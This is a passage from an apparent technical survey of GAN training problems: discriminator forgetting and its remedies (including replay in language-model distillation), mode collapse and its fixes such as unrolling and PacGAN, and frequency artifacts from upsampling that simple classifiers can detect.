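Here $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^*$ is its saved earlier value, and $F_i$ is the square of the loss gradient for that weight, used as a measure of the weight's importance. A GAN has no clear boundaries between tasks, so they saved the weights at fixed intervals. They also discounted older values, because the penalty could otherwise tie the discriminator to a poor early version of itself. They got their best results on the eight clusters by saving the weights every ten steps and discounting older values by 1% at each save, which halves an older value's influence in about 690 steps.

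EWC cut the distance between the generated and real distributions from 19.6 to 11.9. Pulling every weight toward zero, which preserves nothing about old fakes, still cut it to 15.2, so more than half of the improvement may come from restraining the discriminator rather than from remembering them. On CIFAR-10, EWC improved FID from 41.4 to 34.8 for a basic GAN, but only from 30.2 to 29.7 for a GAN with a gradient penalty. This may be because gradient penalties already prevent some forgetting, although the better model also had less room to improve.

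### A second task that stays the same

Chen and colleagues gave the discriminator a task that doesn't depend on the generator. They rotated real images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the discriminator to predict the rotation as well as to detect fakes. The discriminator needs features such as legs and heads to tell which way up a dog is, however the generator changes. In the toy test with changing classes, adding the rotation task let the classifier keep improving.

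On ImageNet, the rotation task improved the best FID of three runs from 56.7 to 47.6. Changing the generator's normalization layers as well improved it to 43.9, close to the 42.1 of a GAN trained with class labels. With both changes, the last layer of the discriminator predicted the class with 38.3% accuracy, compared with 33.7% for the GAN trained with labels. On celebrity faces, the rotation task made FID slightly worse, from 23.8 to 26.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that the faces are too alike and that rotation provides little information about them.

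In another of their experiments, on CIFAR-10, one standard GAN had an average FID of 87.9 with one discriminator update per generator step and 20.2 with two. Adding the rotation task lowered the FID to 19.7 with only one update. A second update on current fakes helped almost as much as the rotation task, so part of the problem may have been the discriminator lagging behind the generator rather than forgetting.

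Chen and colleagues also reward the generator for images whose rotation the discriminator can predict. This removes the theoretical guarantee that the generator will match the real data, so they suggest phasing out the reward during training.

### Keeping old fakes

A more direct remedy is to keep training on old fakes, which is called replay. In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) introduced a history buffer that stores past fakes. Their generator, called a refiner, makes computer-rendered pictures of eyes look like photographs, which they use to train a network that estimates where a person is looking. They reasoned that anything the refiner has ever produced is fake, so the discriminator should still recognize it. Half of the fakes in each discriminator batch come from the current refiner and half from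 the buffer. After each step, new images replace a random part of the buffer.

Without the buffer, the refined eyes had obvious artifacts, especially around the corners, and the gaze network's average error was 12.2 degrees, compared with 7.8 degrees with the buffer. Training the network on the original rendered images gave an error of 11.2 degrees, so refinement without the buffer appears to have made the data slightly worse.

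### Persistent negatives in language models

Ma and colleagues applied replay to GAD, the method that trains a small language model to imitate GPT-5-Chat against a co-trained discriminator. The discriminator learns from comparisons, each containing a prompt, the teacher's answer and a student's answer. Ma and colleagues keep the 4,096 most recent comparisons and draw half of each discriminator batch of 256 from them. These past comparisons replace new ones, so the amount of discriminator training stays the same. The student still learns only from its newest answers.

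Their theorem shows how the pool changes the reward. For one prompt, let $\tau(y)$ be the teacher's probability of giving answer $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability of $y$ among the negatives, the student answers used to train the discriminator. Let $d$ be the score of answer $i$ minus that of answer $j$. This pair of answers contributes

$$\tau_i q_j \log(1+e^{-d}) + \tau_j q_i \log(1+e^{d})$$

to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^d = \tau_i q_j / (\tau_j q_i)$. The scores that satisfy this for every pair are

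$$r^*(y) = \log\frac{\tau(y)}{q(y)} + c,$$

where $c$ is the same for all answers to the prompt. The theorem assumes a finite set of answers, all with positive probability under both distributions, and a discriminator that can assign any scores.

In the earlier example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the student does the reverse. Drawing half of the negatives from a pool with equal numbers of A and B makes them 35% A and 65% B, so the score gap falls from 2.77 to

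$$\log\frac{0.8/0.35}{0.2/0.65} \approx 2.01.$$

The judge still scores A higher but responds less to the student's latest shift. By itself, this smaller gap would not affect the student's training, because the algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt. With only two kinds of answer, gaps of 2.77 and 2.01 produce practically the same update. Ma and colleagues note that the pool affects training when it changes the order of the scores or their relative spacing, which requires at least three kinds of answer.

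The second example has three kinds of answer: a correct one, a hallucinated one and an unhelpful refusal. If the student suddenly switches from hallucinations to refusals, its new answers give the discriminator almost no training on hallucinations. When half the batch comes from the pool of past comparisons, the total loss is at least half the loss on those comparisons, so a total of 0.1 means their loss is at most 0.2. A discriminator that couldn't tell the answers apart would have a loss of 0.69 on them.

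Ma and colleagues trained two student models, with three paired runs each, and had three other language models grade the answers on four sets of prompts. A score of 50 means the students' answers were rated equal to the reference answers.

| Student | Grading model | Before training | New answers only | With past comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
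| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Past comparisons added 1.0 to 2.0 points on average, and the difference was positive in all 24 combinations of student, grader and prompt set. Those results overlap heavily because the graders scored the same answers. The gains are also modest, since near parity one point corresponds to about 0.3 on the graders' ten-point scale if the reference answer gets an 8.

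In one run, they also tested the discriminator on the student's newest answers before each of 748 updates. When the discriminator trained only on new answers, its accuracy fell below chance six times, meaning it preferred the student's answers to the teacher's more often than not. When it also trained on past comparisons, this happened once, and its lowest accuracy rose from 41.4% to 46.1%. Each discriminator faced a different student, so the steadier accuracy may partly reflect a steadier student. The test also doesn't measure forgetting directly, which would require scoring old answers with later discriminators, as Thanh-Tung and Tran did with old digits.

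The pool holds only the last 16 steps of comparisons, about 2% of the adversarial phase, so it can't preserve what the discriminator learned about a fault that disappeared 100 steps ago. The improvement probably comes from smoothing out recent changes in the student rather than from long-term memory.

### The price of a longer memory

Old fakes bias the discriminator away from the current generator. Suppose the student in the two-answer example learns to match the teacher exactly, while A and B are still equally common in the pool. The mixed negatives are then 65% A and 35% B, and the ideal score of A is still 0.77 higher than that of B, so the student is rewarded for producing even more A. The reward can't correct this until the pool is refreshed, because with the old pool A scores higher even if the student produces nothing else.

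Ma and colleagues describe the trade-off in terms of bias and variance. A discriminator trained only on new answers is unbiased but varies more from one training run to another. Its expected squared error is $V_{\text{new}}$. With a pool of old answers, the error is $V_{\text{pool}} + B^2$, where $V$ is the variance and $B$ is the bias that old answers introduce. The pool helps if it reduces the variance by more than $B^2$. In the original two-answer example, the bias in the gap is 0.77, so the variance of the gap would have to fall by more than 0.59. Ma and colleagues assume this condition in their proof and do not measure the variance or the bias.

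Storing old fakes also has practical drawbacks. Liang and colleagues point out that using them for half of a fixed batch halves the number of current fakes. Thanh-Tung and Tran object that the number of samples needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension, which makes stored fakes inefficient for images. This objection is weaker if the buffer only has to contain examples of faults that are likely to return.

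A biased discriminator does less damage when its score is only part of the reward. Damani and colleagues give no reward to an answer that fails their correctness test. An outdated discriminator could therefore distort the style the model learns, but it couldn't cause a wrong answer to be rewarded if the test catches it.

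## Why do generators drop part of the data?

A generator can produce outputs that each look realistic but together cover only part of the data, a problem called mode collapse. A mode is a cluster of similar examples, such as the sixes in a set of handwritten digits. In the worst case, the generator returns the same output for every noise vector. *Generative Adversarial Networks* illustrates a milder case, in which a GAN draws only sixes. Goodfellow's tutorial describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common.

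Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) point out in *PacGAN* that the term "mode collapse" covers two different failures. A generator trained on animal pictures may never produce a lizard, or it may turn very different noise vectors into the same picture of a lizard. Either can happen without the other. For example, if the data consists of two equally common images, a generator that maps half of its noise to each one matches the data exactly, even though it turns many different noise vectors into the same image.

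Missing modes are hard to notice by eye. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) observe in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that a grid of samples can't reveal every missing mode if the data has more modes than the grid has pictures. Dropping rare modes can even make the pictures look better, because the remaining pictures are more typical and more of the network's capacity can go to them.

### How a judge of single outputs misses repetition

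In the earlier example, half of the data is A and half is B. If the generator produces only B, the ideal discriminator scores B at $0.5/(0.5+1)$, or 0.33, and A at $0.5/(0.5+0)$, or 1. Retraining the discriminator therefore lowers the score of an output that the generator makes too often. But the discriminator is fixed during a generator update and scores each output separately. Every copy of B gets the same signal to become A, and that signal doesn't weaken once half of them have changed. If the generator moves them all to A, retraining swaps the scores, and the outputs are pushed back toward B.

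According to Salimans and colleagues (2016), generators drop part of the data because outputs that are close together get similar gradients, so they all move toward whichever point the discriminator currently rates as most realistic. Once the outputs are identical, gradient descent can't separate them, and the discriminator's gradients move them together as a single point.

Metz and colleagues showed the resulting cycle on eight Gaussian clusters arranged in a ring. The generator put nearly all its outputs on one cluster. When the discriminator learned to reject that cluster, the generator moved to another, and this repeated without settling. The cycle can occur even if the discriminator forgets nothing, because a cluster's ideal score rises when the generator stops producing samples there. A GAN that drew handwritten digits one column at a time cycled in a similar way, through digit-like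 blobs.

Goodfellow explains the dropped data by the order in which the two networks move, and *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) works through this explanation. If the generator chooses its distribution first and the discriminator then replies, the generator does best by matching the data. If the discriminator moves first, the generator does best by producing a single high-scoring output. Alternating gradient steps don't favor either order, so training can behave as if the discriminator moved first, even though the GAN objective has the generator move first.

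### Letting the generator anticipate the reply

Unrolled GANs, the method that Metz and colleagues introduced, bring training closer to the first game. Before each generator step, the algorithm simulates $K$ discriminator updates and calculates the generator's loss against the result:

$$f_K(\theta_G, \theta_D) = f\big(\theta_G,\ \theta_D^K(\theta_G, \theta_D)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the usual GAN objective, $\theta_G$ and $\theta_D$ are the two networks' weights, and $\theta_D^K$ is the discriminator's weights after the simulated updates. The gradient has two terms:

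$$\frac{df_K}{d\theta_G} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_G} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}.$$

The first term treats the updated discriminator as fixed, and the second measures how a change in the generator would alter the discriminator's updates. If making more B would lead the discriminator to lower its score for B, the second term accounts for that drop before it happens. Giving the discriminator $K$ extra actual updates before each generator step would supply only the first term.

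With ten simulated updates, the generator quickly spread over all eight clusters and stayed there. Metz and colleagues then used a harder dataset, in which each image stacks three handwritten digits as its red, green and blue channels, giving 1,000 types of image. A type counts as covered if at least one of 25,600 generated images belongs to it. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, simulating ten updates raised coverage from about 31 types to 327. They had to use small networks for this test, because larger ones covered all 1,000 types without simulated updates. The computation needed for each training step also grows in proportion to the number of simulated updates.

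CIFAR-10 photographs have no full list of types to check a generator against, so "Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks" searched for the noise input that made each generator's output most closely match a given training image. It compared generators trained with zero, one, five and ten simulated discriminator updates. The ten-step version gave the best match for 61% of the images, and the zero-step version, which is a standard GAN, did so for less than 1%. Samples from all four looked about equally good.

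### Judges that see several outputs at once

Salimans and colleagues took a different approach and gave the discriminator information about the rest of the batch. Their method, minibatch discrimination, computes several short vectors for each image and adds up their similarity to the corresponding vectors of the other images:

$$o(x_i)_b = \sum_j \exp\big(-\|M_{i,b} - M_{j,b}\|_1\big).$$

$M_{i,b}$ is the $b$-th vector for image $i$. Identical images contribute 1 to the sum and very different ones almost nothing, so a collapsed batch produces large sums. The discriminator still scores each image separately, but uses these sums as additional features. The later Progressive GAN used a simpler statistic, which *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017) describes as the average standard deviation of the features across the batch.

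PacGAN makes an even smaller change, since only the discriminator's first layer has to grow. The discriminator receives a pack of $m$ images, either all real or all generated, and classifies the pack as a whole.

An example with ten equally common digits shows why judging several samples together helps. One generator never draws two of the digits and draws each of the others 12.5% of the time. A second draws all ten, but five of them 6% of the time each and the other five 14% of the time each. A judge that sees one digit at a time can be at most 60% accurate against either generator. If it sees two at a time, its maximum accuracy rises to 68% against the first generator but only 62% against the second. With three at a time, the maximums are 74% and 64%. Larger packs therefore penalize missing digits more than uneven proportions. Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

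They also repeated the stacked-digit test, using Metz and colleagues' network designs but training for five times as long:

| Method | Types covered, discriminator ¼ of generator's size | Types covered, discriminator ½ of generator's size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN | 30.6 | 628.0 | Metz and colleagues |
| Unrolled, 10 steps | 327.2 | 817.4 | Metz and colleagues |
| Standard GAN, longer training | 78.5 | 487.7 | Lin and colleagues |
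| Minibatch discrimination | 264.1 | 837.1 | Lin and colleagues |
| Packs of 2 | 484.5 | 840.7 | Lin and colleagues |
| Packs of 4 | 667.4 | 820.2 | Lin and colleagues |

With the smaller discriminator, packing clearly did best, although its comparison with unrolling is less exact because training times differed. With the larger one, all three remedies reached similar counts. Results also depend heavily on the setup. In a separate test with different networks, packs of two raised coverage from 79 types to all 1,000 in each of ten trials, while minibatch discrimination covered only about 25.

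Counting covered types is a lenient measure. In a sample of 26,000 images, a type that should appear 26 times but appears only once on average still has a 63% chance of being counted. But in that separate test, the packed GAN also came close to the right proportions. The KL divergence from equal proportions, which is zero when all types are equally common, fell from 4.50 to 0.06.

### How many images can fool a finite discriminator

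Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that a GAN's optimum matches the data assumes a discriminator of unlimited capacity. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) asked what happens if it has only $p$ parameters. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of real images, and let $\hat\mu$ be a generator that only repeats $m$ images drawn from it, each equally often. They prove that if

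$$m \ge \frac{c\,p\log(p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

then, with probability at least $1 - e^{-p}$, every discriminator $D$ with $p$ parameters satisfies

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat\mu}[D(x)]\,\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The factor $c$ also depends on how sharply the scores can change with the weights. About $(p \log p)/\varepsilon^2$ distinct images are enough to fool every discriminator with $p$ parameters to within $\varepsilon$, however varied the real data is.

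The proof works by counting discriminators. For any one discriminator with scores between 0 and 1, the average score over $m$ random images differs from the true average by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent only about $e^{p\log(p/\varepsilon)}$ meaningfully different discriminators. When $m\varepsilon^2$ is large compared with $p\log(p/\varepsilon)$, it is unlikely that any of them gives the $m$ images an average score more than about $\varepsilon$ from the true average. More real training images don't help, because the limit comes from the size of the discriminator.

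For a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 1.6 billion images if the constant is 1. A generator that produced that many different images would hardly look collapsed. The theorem shows that such a generator exists but not that training finds it, so experiments are needed to tell whether real GANs collapse this way.

### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated the number of distinct images from how soon duplicates appear. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Similarly, if a generator produces $N$ images with equal probability, the chance of at least one duplicate among $s$ samples is approximately

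$$1 - e^{-s^2/2N}.$$

This reaches 50% when $N$ is about $0.72s^2$. Arora and Zhang round this to $s^2$.

Generated images are almost never identical pixel for pixel, so the test looks for near-duplicates. A program picks the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, and people check them for duplicates. For DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN trained on about 200,000 celebrity photographs, a batch of 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. That suggests DCGAN can produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than in the training set. The duplicates weren't copies of training photographs, so the GAN had not simply memorized its data. ALI, a GAN with an extra network that maps images back to noise, needed batches of about 1,000 for duplicates to appear that often, which suggests up to a million distinct faces.

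The estimate assumes that all images are equally likely. If one image made up 10% of the output and the rest never repeated, 20 samples would probably contain a duplicate, and the test would suggest that the generator could produce only a few hundred images. Arora and Zhang note that such an imbalance would itself be a failure of training. The test also needs sharp images. It was inconclusive for variational autoencoders, an older type of generator, because the faces they produced were too blurry to compare.

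In a rough first experiment, the estimated number of faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before leveling off, as the theorem suggests it might. Lin and colleagues found a less regular pattern when they tested four discriminator sizes with batches of 1,024 faces. The chance of a duplicate was 100% for the smallest discriminator, then 42%, 86% and 65% as the size increased. Packs of two lowered these figures to 33%, 0%, 0% and 17%.

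### Does the choice of divergence matter?

Researchers disagree about whether mode collapse comes from the objective or from the way the two networks train. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) treats these as separate viewpoints. The case against the objective rests on the reverse KL divergence,

$$\text{KL}(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) = \sum_x p_g(x)\log\frac{p_g(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}.$$

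Reverse KL divergence is infinite if the generator produces an output that never occurs in the data, but real examples that it never produces add nothing to the sum. Minimizing it therefore favors a generator that avoids unrealistic outputs, even if it misses real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019) argues that reverse KL dominates the non-saturating loss and that this causes mode collapse.

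But reverse KL doesn't favor collapse when the generator can cover all the data. In the example with A and B, the divergence is $\log 2$, or 0.69, when the generator produces only B. It falls to 0.37 when 10% of the output is A, and to zero at an even split. Reverse KL leads to missing modes only when the generator can't represent them all well, and Goodfellow objects that GANs often produce fewer modes than their capacity allows. He adds that GANs trained to minimize the forward KL divergence also tend to produce few modes, even though that divergence is infinite if the generator misses any part of the data. He therefore attributes the problem to the training procedure.

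Later experiments support him. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, found that GANs can learn distributions where the divergence view predicts they will fail. In Lin and colleagues' tests, changing the divergence didn't prevent collapse. They trained a small GAN with the Wasserstein loss, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It covered only 314 of the 1,000 digit types, while packs of two raised this to 928.

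The generator's structure also affects whether it drops part of the data. *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Durr, Mroueh and colleagues, 2022) replaced the generator with a set of particles, each standing for one output, and varied how strongly moving one particle moves the others. Changing this coupling alone could cause mode collapse.

Theories based on divergences usually assume an ideal discriminator, which GAN training never has. The choice of divergence may matter more when training can follow the divergence more closely, as in some methods for speeding up diffusion models.

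### Few-step generators compared with their teachers

A student model that needs only a few sampling steps often produces less varied images than the diffusion model it learned from. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared five such students with their teachers on four benchmarks in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ images for a prompt meets the benchmark's criterion. Where scores were continuous, they measured the expected best score among the $k$ images.

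Suppose a student succeeds 90% of the time on one prompt and never on another, while its teacher succeeds 30% of the time on both. With one image per prompt, the student leads by 45% to 30%. With ten, the teacher leads by 97% to 50%. In the real comparisons, every student led with one image per prompt, but its teacher caught up within 256 images in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The exception was LCM-SDXL, which stayed ahead on all four benchmarks. It was trained to follow its teacher's denoising path in fewer steps, without a discriminator.

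Variety also fell when accuracy was equal. On three prompts that both models always got right, images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were 2.5 to 3.4 times farther apart in CLIP's feature space than those from its adversarially trained student, Turbo.

These students differ in more than their objectives, so Wang and colleagues also trained several four-step students from the same teacher, FLUX.1-dev. One used an adversarial loss (ADD), another combined an adversarial loss with distribution matching (DMD2), and a third used neither and imitated the teacher's path (MeanFlow). The ADD student's images were much less varied than the teacher's throughout training, and the DMD2 student's became less varied as training went on. The MeanFlow student's variety stayed nearly constant. By the end of training, the ADD student outperformed the teacher with up to 16 images per prompt but did worse with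 32 or 64, while the MeanFlow student remained ahead of the teacher.

This is good evidence that the objective matters, but it doesn't settle the dispute over divergences. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of variety in distribution matching to its reverse-KL-like objective, and describes adversarial losses as one existing way to broaden coverage. ADD has no such matching term and still lost variety, so reverse KL can't be the only cause.

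The measured loss of diversity also depends on the metric. *SenseFlow* (2025) tested the effect of its discriminator with 16 images for each of 23 prompts. A measure of visual difference between images changed by 1% to 2%, but for one model, SDXL, the variance of CLIP features fell by about 19%, from 0.0985 to 0.0802, a change the paper calls mild.

Much of the variety seems to disappear in the first denoising step, which largely sets an image's layout. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) used the teacher for that part of denoising, left the student's last three steps unchanged, and recovered most of the variety. Adding a tiny trainable component to the first step of a frozen FLUX student increased one measure of variety by 48%.

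A student model may also still be able to produce the images missing from its usual output. SDXL-Lightning, a student trained partly with a discriminator, produces near-identical head portraits for the prompt "a photo of a bald eagle". In *TWIST*, Baghayi-Nejad, Kim and Ye (2026) trained a small network to adjust only the input noise, and the same frozen student then produced eagles in varied poses and scenes.

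## Which frequency artifacts do discriminators miss?

Besides mode collapse, discriminators have missed faults that appear in almost every image. Around 2020, several research groups found that very simple classifiers could separate GAN images from photographs almost perfectly by measuring the finest patterns in each image. The discriminators used to train those GANs were much larger networks with the same task.

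### An image as a sum of waves

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each a regular pattern of light and dark stripes with its own width and direction. The image's spectrum is the strength of each wave. Wide stripes have a low frequency and represent gradual changes, such as the shading of a cheek, while narrow stripes have a high frequency and represent edges, hair and noise. The highest-frequency wave a digital image can contain alternates between light and dark at every pixel.

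Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, because neighboring pixels tend to have similar colors. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer et al., 2020) cites the usual rule that a wave's power falls roughly with the square of its frequency, so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power. A generator can therefore get the high frequencies badly wrong without people noticing much difference.

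Many studies reduce the spectrum to a profile, which gives the average strength at each frequency over all directions. Profiles are easy to compare, but they discard direction, so vertical and horizontal stripes of the same width have the same profile.

### How upsampling copies the spectrum

A convolutional generator usually starts from a small grid of numbers and doubles its width and height several times. Each doubling, or upsampling step, has to put something in the new positions. Suppose a row of four pixels has the values 2, 2, 8, 8. To measure how strongly the enlarged row alternates from pixel to pixel, add up the values in odd positions and subtract those in even positions:

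| Method | Enlarged row | Alternation |
|---|---|---|
| Insert zeros | 2, 0, 2, 0, 8, 0, 8, 0 | 20 |
| Copy the nearest value | 2, 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 |
| Average the two neighbors | 2, 2, 2, 5, 8, 8, 8, 5 | 0 |

The last 5 averages 8 with the 2 at the start, because the Fourier transform treats the row as repeating. With inserted zeros, the alternation is 20, exactly the sum of the row. This always happens. The Fourier transform of a row of $N$ values $a_j$ is

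$$\hat a_k = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} a_j\, e^{-2\pi i\, jk/N}.$$

After zero insertion, the value $a_j$ sits at position $2j$ in a row of length $2N$, which gives

$$\hat a^{\text{up}}_k = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} a_j\, e^{-2\pi i\,(2j)k/(2N)} = \hat a_{k \bmod N}.$$

As $k$ runs from 0 to $2N-1$, the original spectrum appears twice. The component at $k=0$ is the row's total brightness, usually the strongest part of a photograph. It reappears at $k=N$, the highest frequency, as a pixel-by-pixel alternation.

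A learned filter can then fill the gaps. The weights ½, 1, ½ fill them perfectly and give the third row of the table. With slightly different weights, such as 0.4, 1, 0.4, a uniform gray row of 5s becomes 5, 4, 5, 4. Applying the same filter both across and down leaves a faint grid, often called a checkerboard artifact. Zero insertion followed by a learned filter is called transposed convolution, and many early GANs used it.

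Interpolation removes the alternation but also weakens other fine patterns, because averaging neighbors multiplies component $k$ of the copied spectrum by $1+\cos(\pi k/N)$, which falls from 2 at $k=0$ to 0 at $k=N$. In the example, the sharp edge between 2 and 8 becomes a ramp through 5, and later filters have to restore the lost sharpness.

In *Watch your Up-Convolution*, Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) derived that zero insertion adds high-frequency noise and that interpolation leaves too little fine detail. They confirmed both effects in a small autoencoder, a network that shrinks an image and then reconstructs it. Filters 3 pixels wide couldn't correct the distortion, even with a loss that penalized errors in the spectrum, but three layers of filters 5 pixels wide removed most of it.

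### How accurately simple classifiers found the traces

Durall and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on image profiles alone. It separated real from generated faces with 100% accuracy on two collections, in one case with only 16 labeled training examples. On faces from manipulated videos, accuracy was 85% for single frames. The perfect scores call for some caution because the real and generated images in the high-resolution collection came from different websites and datasets, and differences in file processing may have helped the classifier.

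Frank and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which is related to the Fourier transform and used in JPEG compression, and kept the coefficients for all directions. A linear classifier told StyleGAN faces from photographs with 100% accuracy using DCT coefficients, but with only 75.8% using raw pixels. People playing an online game with the same kind of images reportedly peaked at about 75%. Before classification, Frank and colleagues took the logarithm of each coefficient and rescaled it, so weak frequencies counted as much as strong ones. A discriminator normally receives raw pixels, in which high frequencies are faint.

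Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2019), in *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, used even less information, describing the top quarter of each profile by its overall strength and how quickly it fell. Comparing these two numbers with those of the nearest training examples gave 99.2% accuracy on large images from five generators.

Ordinary JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 85, erased much of this advantage, reducing accuracy to 83.9%. The listed dataset sizes imply five generated images for every real one, so calling every image fake would score almost as high, at 83.3%. When Dzanic and colleagues tested each generator separately against photographs, accuracy on the compressed images ranged from 65.9% to 99.6%.

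Training on damaged images restores some of the accuracy that a network loses on them. Frank and colleagues trained a small network to identify which of four GANs, if any, had made a picture of a bedroom. It was right 99.6% of the time on clean images, but only 49.0% of the time when the researchers added noise to about half of the images. A network trained on noisy images reached 89.6%.

### Does the fault lie in the generator or the discriminator?

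Durall's and Frank's groups both attributed the artifacts to upsampling. Frank and colleagues trained three versions of StyleGAN with increasingly smooth interpolation, and a linear classifier's accuracy at telling their images from photographs fell from 98.2% to 86.0% and then 84.2%. A small neural network still distinguished all three perfectly.

Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, narrowed the cause to the generator's last upsampling step. They varied only that step, because earlier layers work at resolutions too low to represent the highest frequencies of the finished image, and kept the discriminator, the loss and the rest of the generator the same. All 15 setups that inserted zeros had too much high-frequency content, while 22 of the 24 that interpolated had a frequency profile close to that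 of real images.

They then trained Dzanic and colleagues' detector on images from the original GANs and tested it on images from the altered ones. On faces, it detected 68% to 99.9% of images from the zero-inserting GANs but less than 0.5% of those from the interpolating ones. This is strong evidence that the last layer produces the trace that this detector uses. The interpolated images may still have had other traces, since the detector was never trained on them and uses only a profile of the spectrum. The grid that revealed Frank and colleagues' interpolating StyleGANs was visible in the full two-dimensional spectrum.

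An explanation based only on the generator also doesn't account for why the artifact survives training. If a classifier with two numbers can spot it, the discriminator should learn to penalize it and the generator should learn to remove it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *SSD-GAN*, proposed that the discriminator loses the relevant information because, like most image classifiers, it repeatedly halves the resolution of its input. Averaging pairs of pixels turns both 6, 0, 6, 0 and 3, 3, 3, 3 into 3, 3, so the alternation disappears. Keeping every second pixel instead turns 6, 0, 6, 0 into a uniform 6, 6, which looks like a change in brightness.

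To test this, Chen and colleagues altered the high frequencies of 1,000 photographs and ran StyleGAN's discriminator on them. Its average score hardly changed unless they altered a wide band of frequencies. However, downsampling doesn't have to destroy the information, because a learned filter applied beforehand can detect a fine alternation and pass on a coarse signal that the alternation is there.

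In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) separated the effect of a pattern's frequency from the effect of its strength. They made artificial images with two equally strong groups of waves, one at low frequencies and one at high frequencies. They then removed the generator and used the discriminator's gradients to adjust the pixels of ten images directly. With all three kinds of downsampling they tried, the images acquired the high-frequency waves about as fast as the low-frequency ones. Errors persisted at frequencies where the real images had little power. In photographs these are mostly high frequencies, so a discriminator's difficulty with weak waves looks like difficulty with high frequencies.

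A squared-error loss can put little weight on weak waves. Suppose an image has one wave of strength 100 and another of strength 1. A 10% error in the strong wave adds $10^2 = 100$ to the loss, while doubling the weak one adds only $1^2 = 1$. If the loss compares logarithms instead, the error in the weak wave counts more, adding $(\ln 2)^2 \approx 0.48$ compared with $(\ln 1.1)^2 \approx 0.009$ for the strong wave. In a separate test of generators, Schwarz and colleagues added a logarithmic loss, and the generators learned to remove the excess that zero insertion causes. The learned filters had been capable of this correction all along, but the usual pixel loss barely penalized the excess.

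Schwarz and colleagues found that downsampling still introduced visible artifacts into the images that the discriminator guided, and that a discriminator without downsampling gave closer reconstructions. Their experiment used only ten tiny images at a time, but it answers Chen and colleagues' question more directly than altering photographs does, because high frequencies in photographs are both fine and weak.

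The two explanations are compatible. Upsampling creates the artifact, and training leaves it in place because the training signal barely responds to weak waves. Results from autoencoders, which have no discriminator, support this view. Chandrasegaran and colleagues found the same excess in an autoencoder that inserted zeros, but not in one that interpolated. Neither explanation is complete, though. StyleGAN2 interpolates, which should leave it with too little high-frequency content, yet Schwarz and colleagues found an excess at its highest frequencies.

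The autoencoder results also matter for diffusion models. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes how these models moved from denoising pixels to denoising a compact code, which a decoder then expands into an image. A decoder that upsamples can leave its own trace, however realistic the code is. VQ-VAE2, one of the five generators Dzanic and colleagues tested, was an autoencoder rather than a GAN. Its images had unusually little fine detail, and the classifier recognized them even after compression, although the high-resolution test used only nine different images. The decoder's layers and later processing affect how visible such a trace is, so accuracies measured on the generators of 2020 may not hold for newer ones.

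### What spectral losses and discriminators fixed

Frank and colleagues tried using the spectrum in training, an obvious remedy if the discriminator barely detects weak frequencies, but it did not help. They tested both a second discriminator that received DCT coefficients and a penalty on the generator's DCT spectrum. With a small weight, neither had any effect, and with a large weight, training collapsed.

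Durall and colleagues added a loss that pulls each generated image's spectral profile toward the average profile of real images, and reported realistic profiles and steadier training. But Chandrasegaran and colleagues found that the published code also changes the last upsampling step to nearest-neighbor copying with three 5-pixel filters. This change usually fixed the profile without the added loss. They also note that the loss passes no gradient from the spectrum to the generator, so the architecture change may explain much of the improvement.

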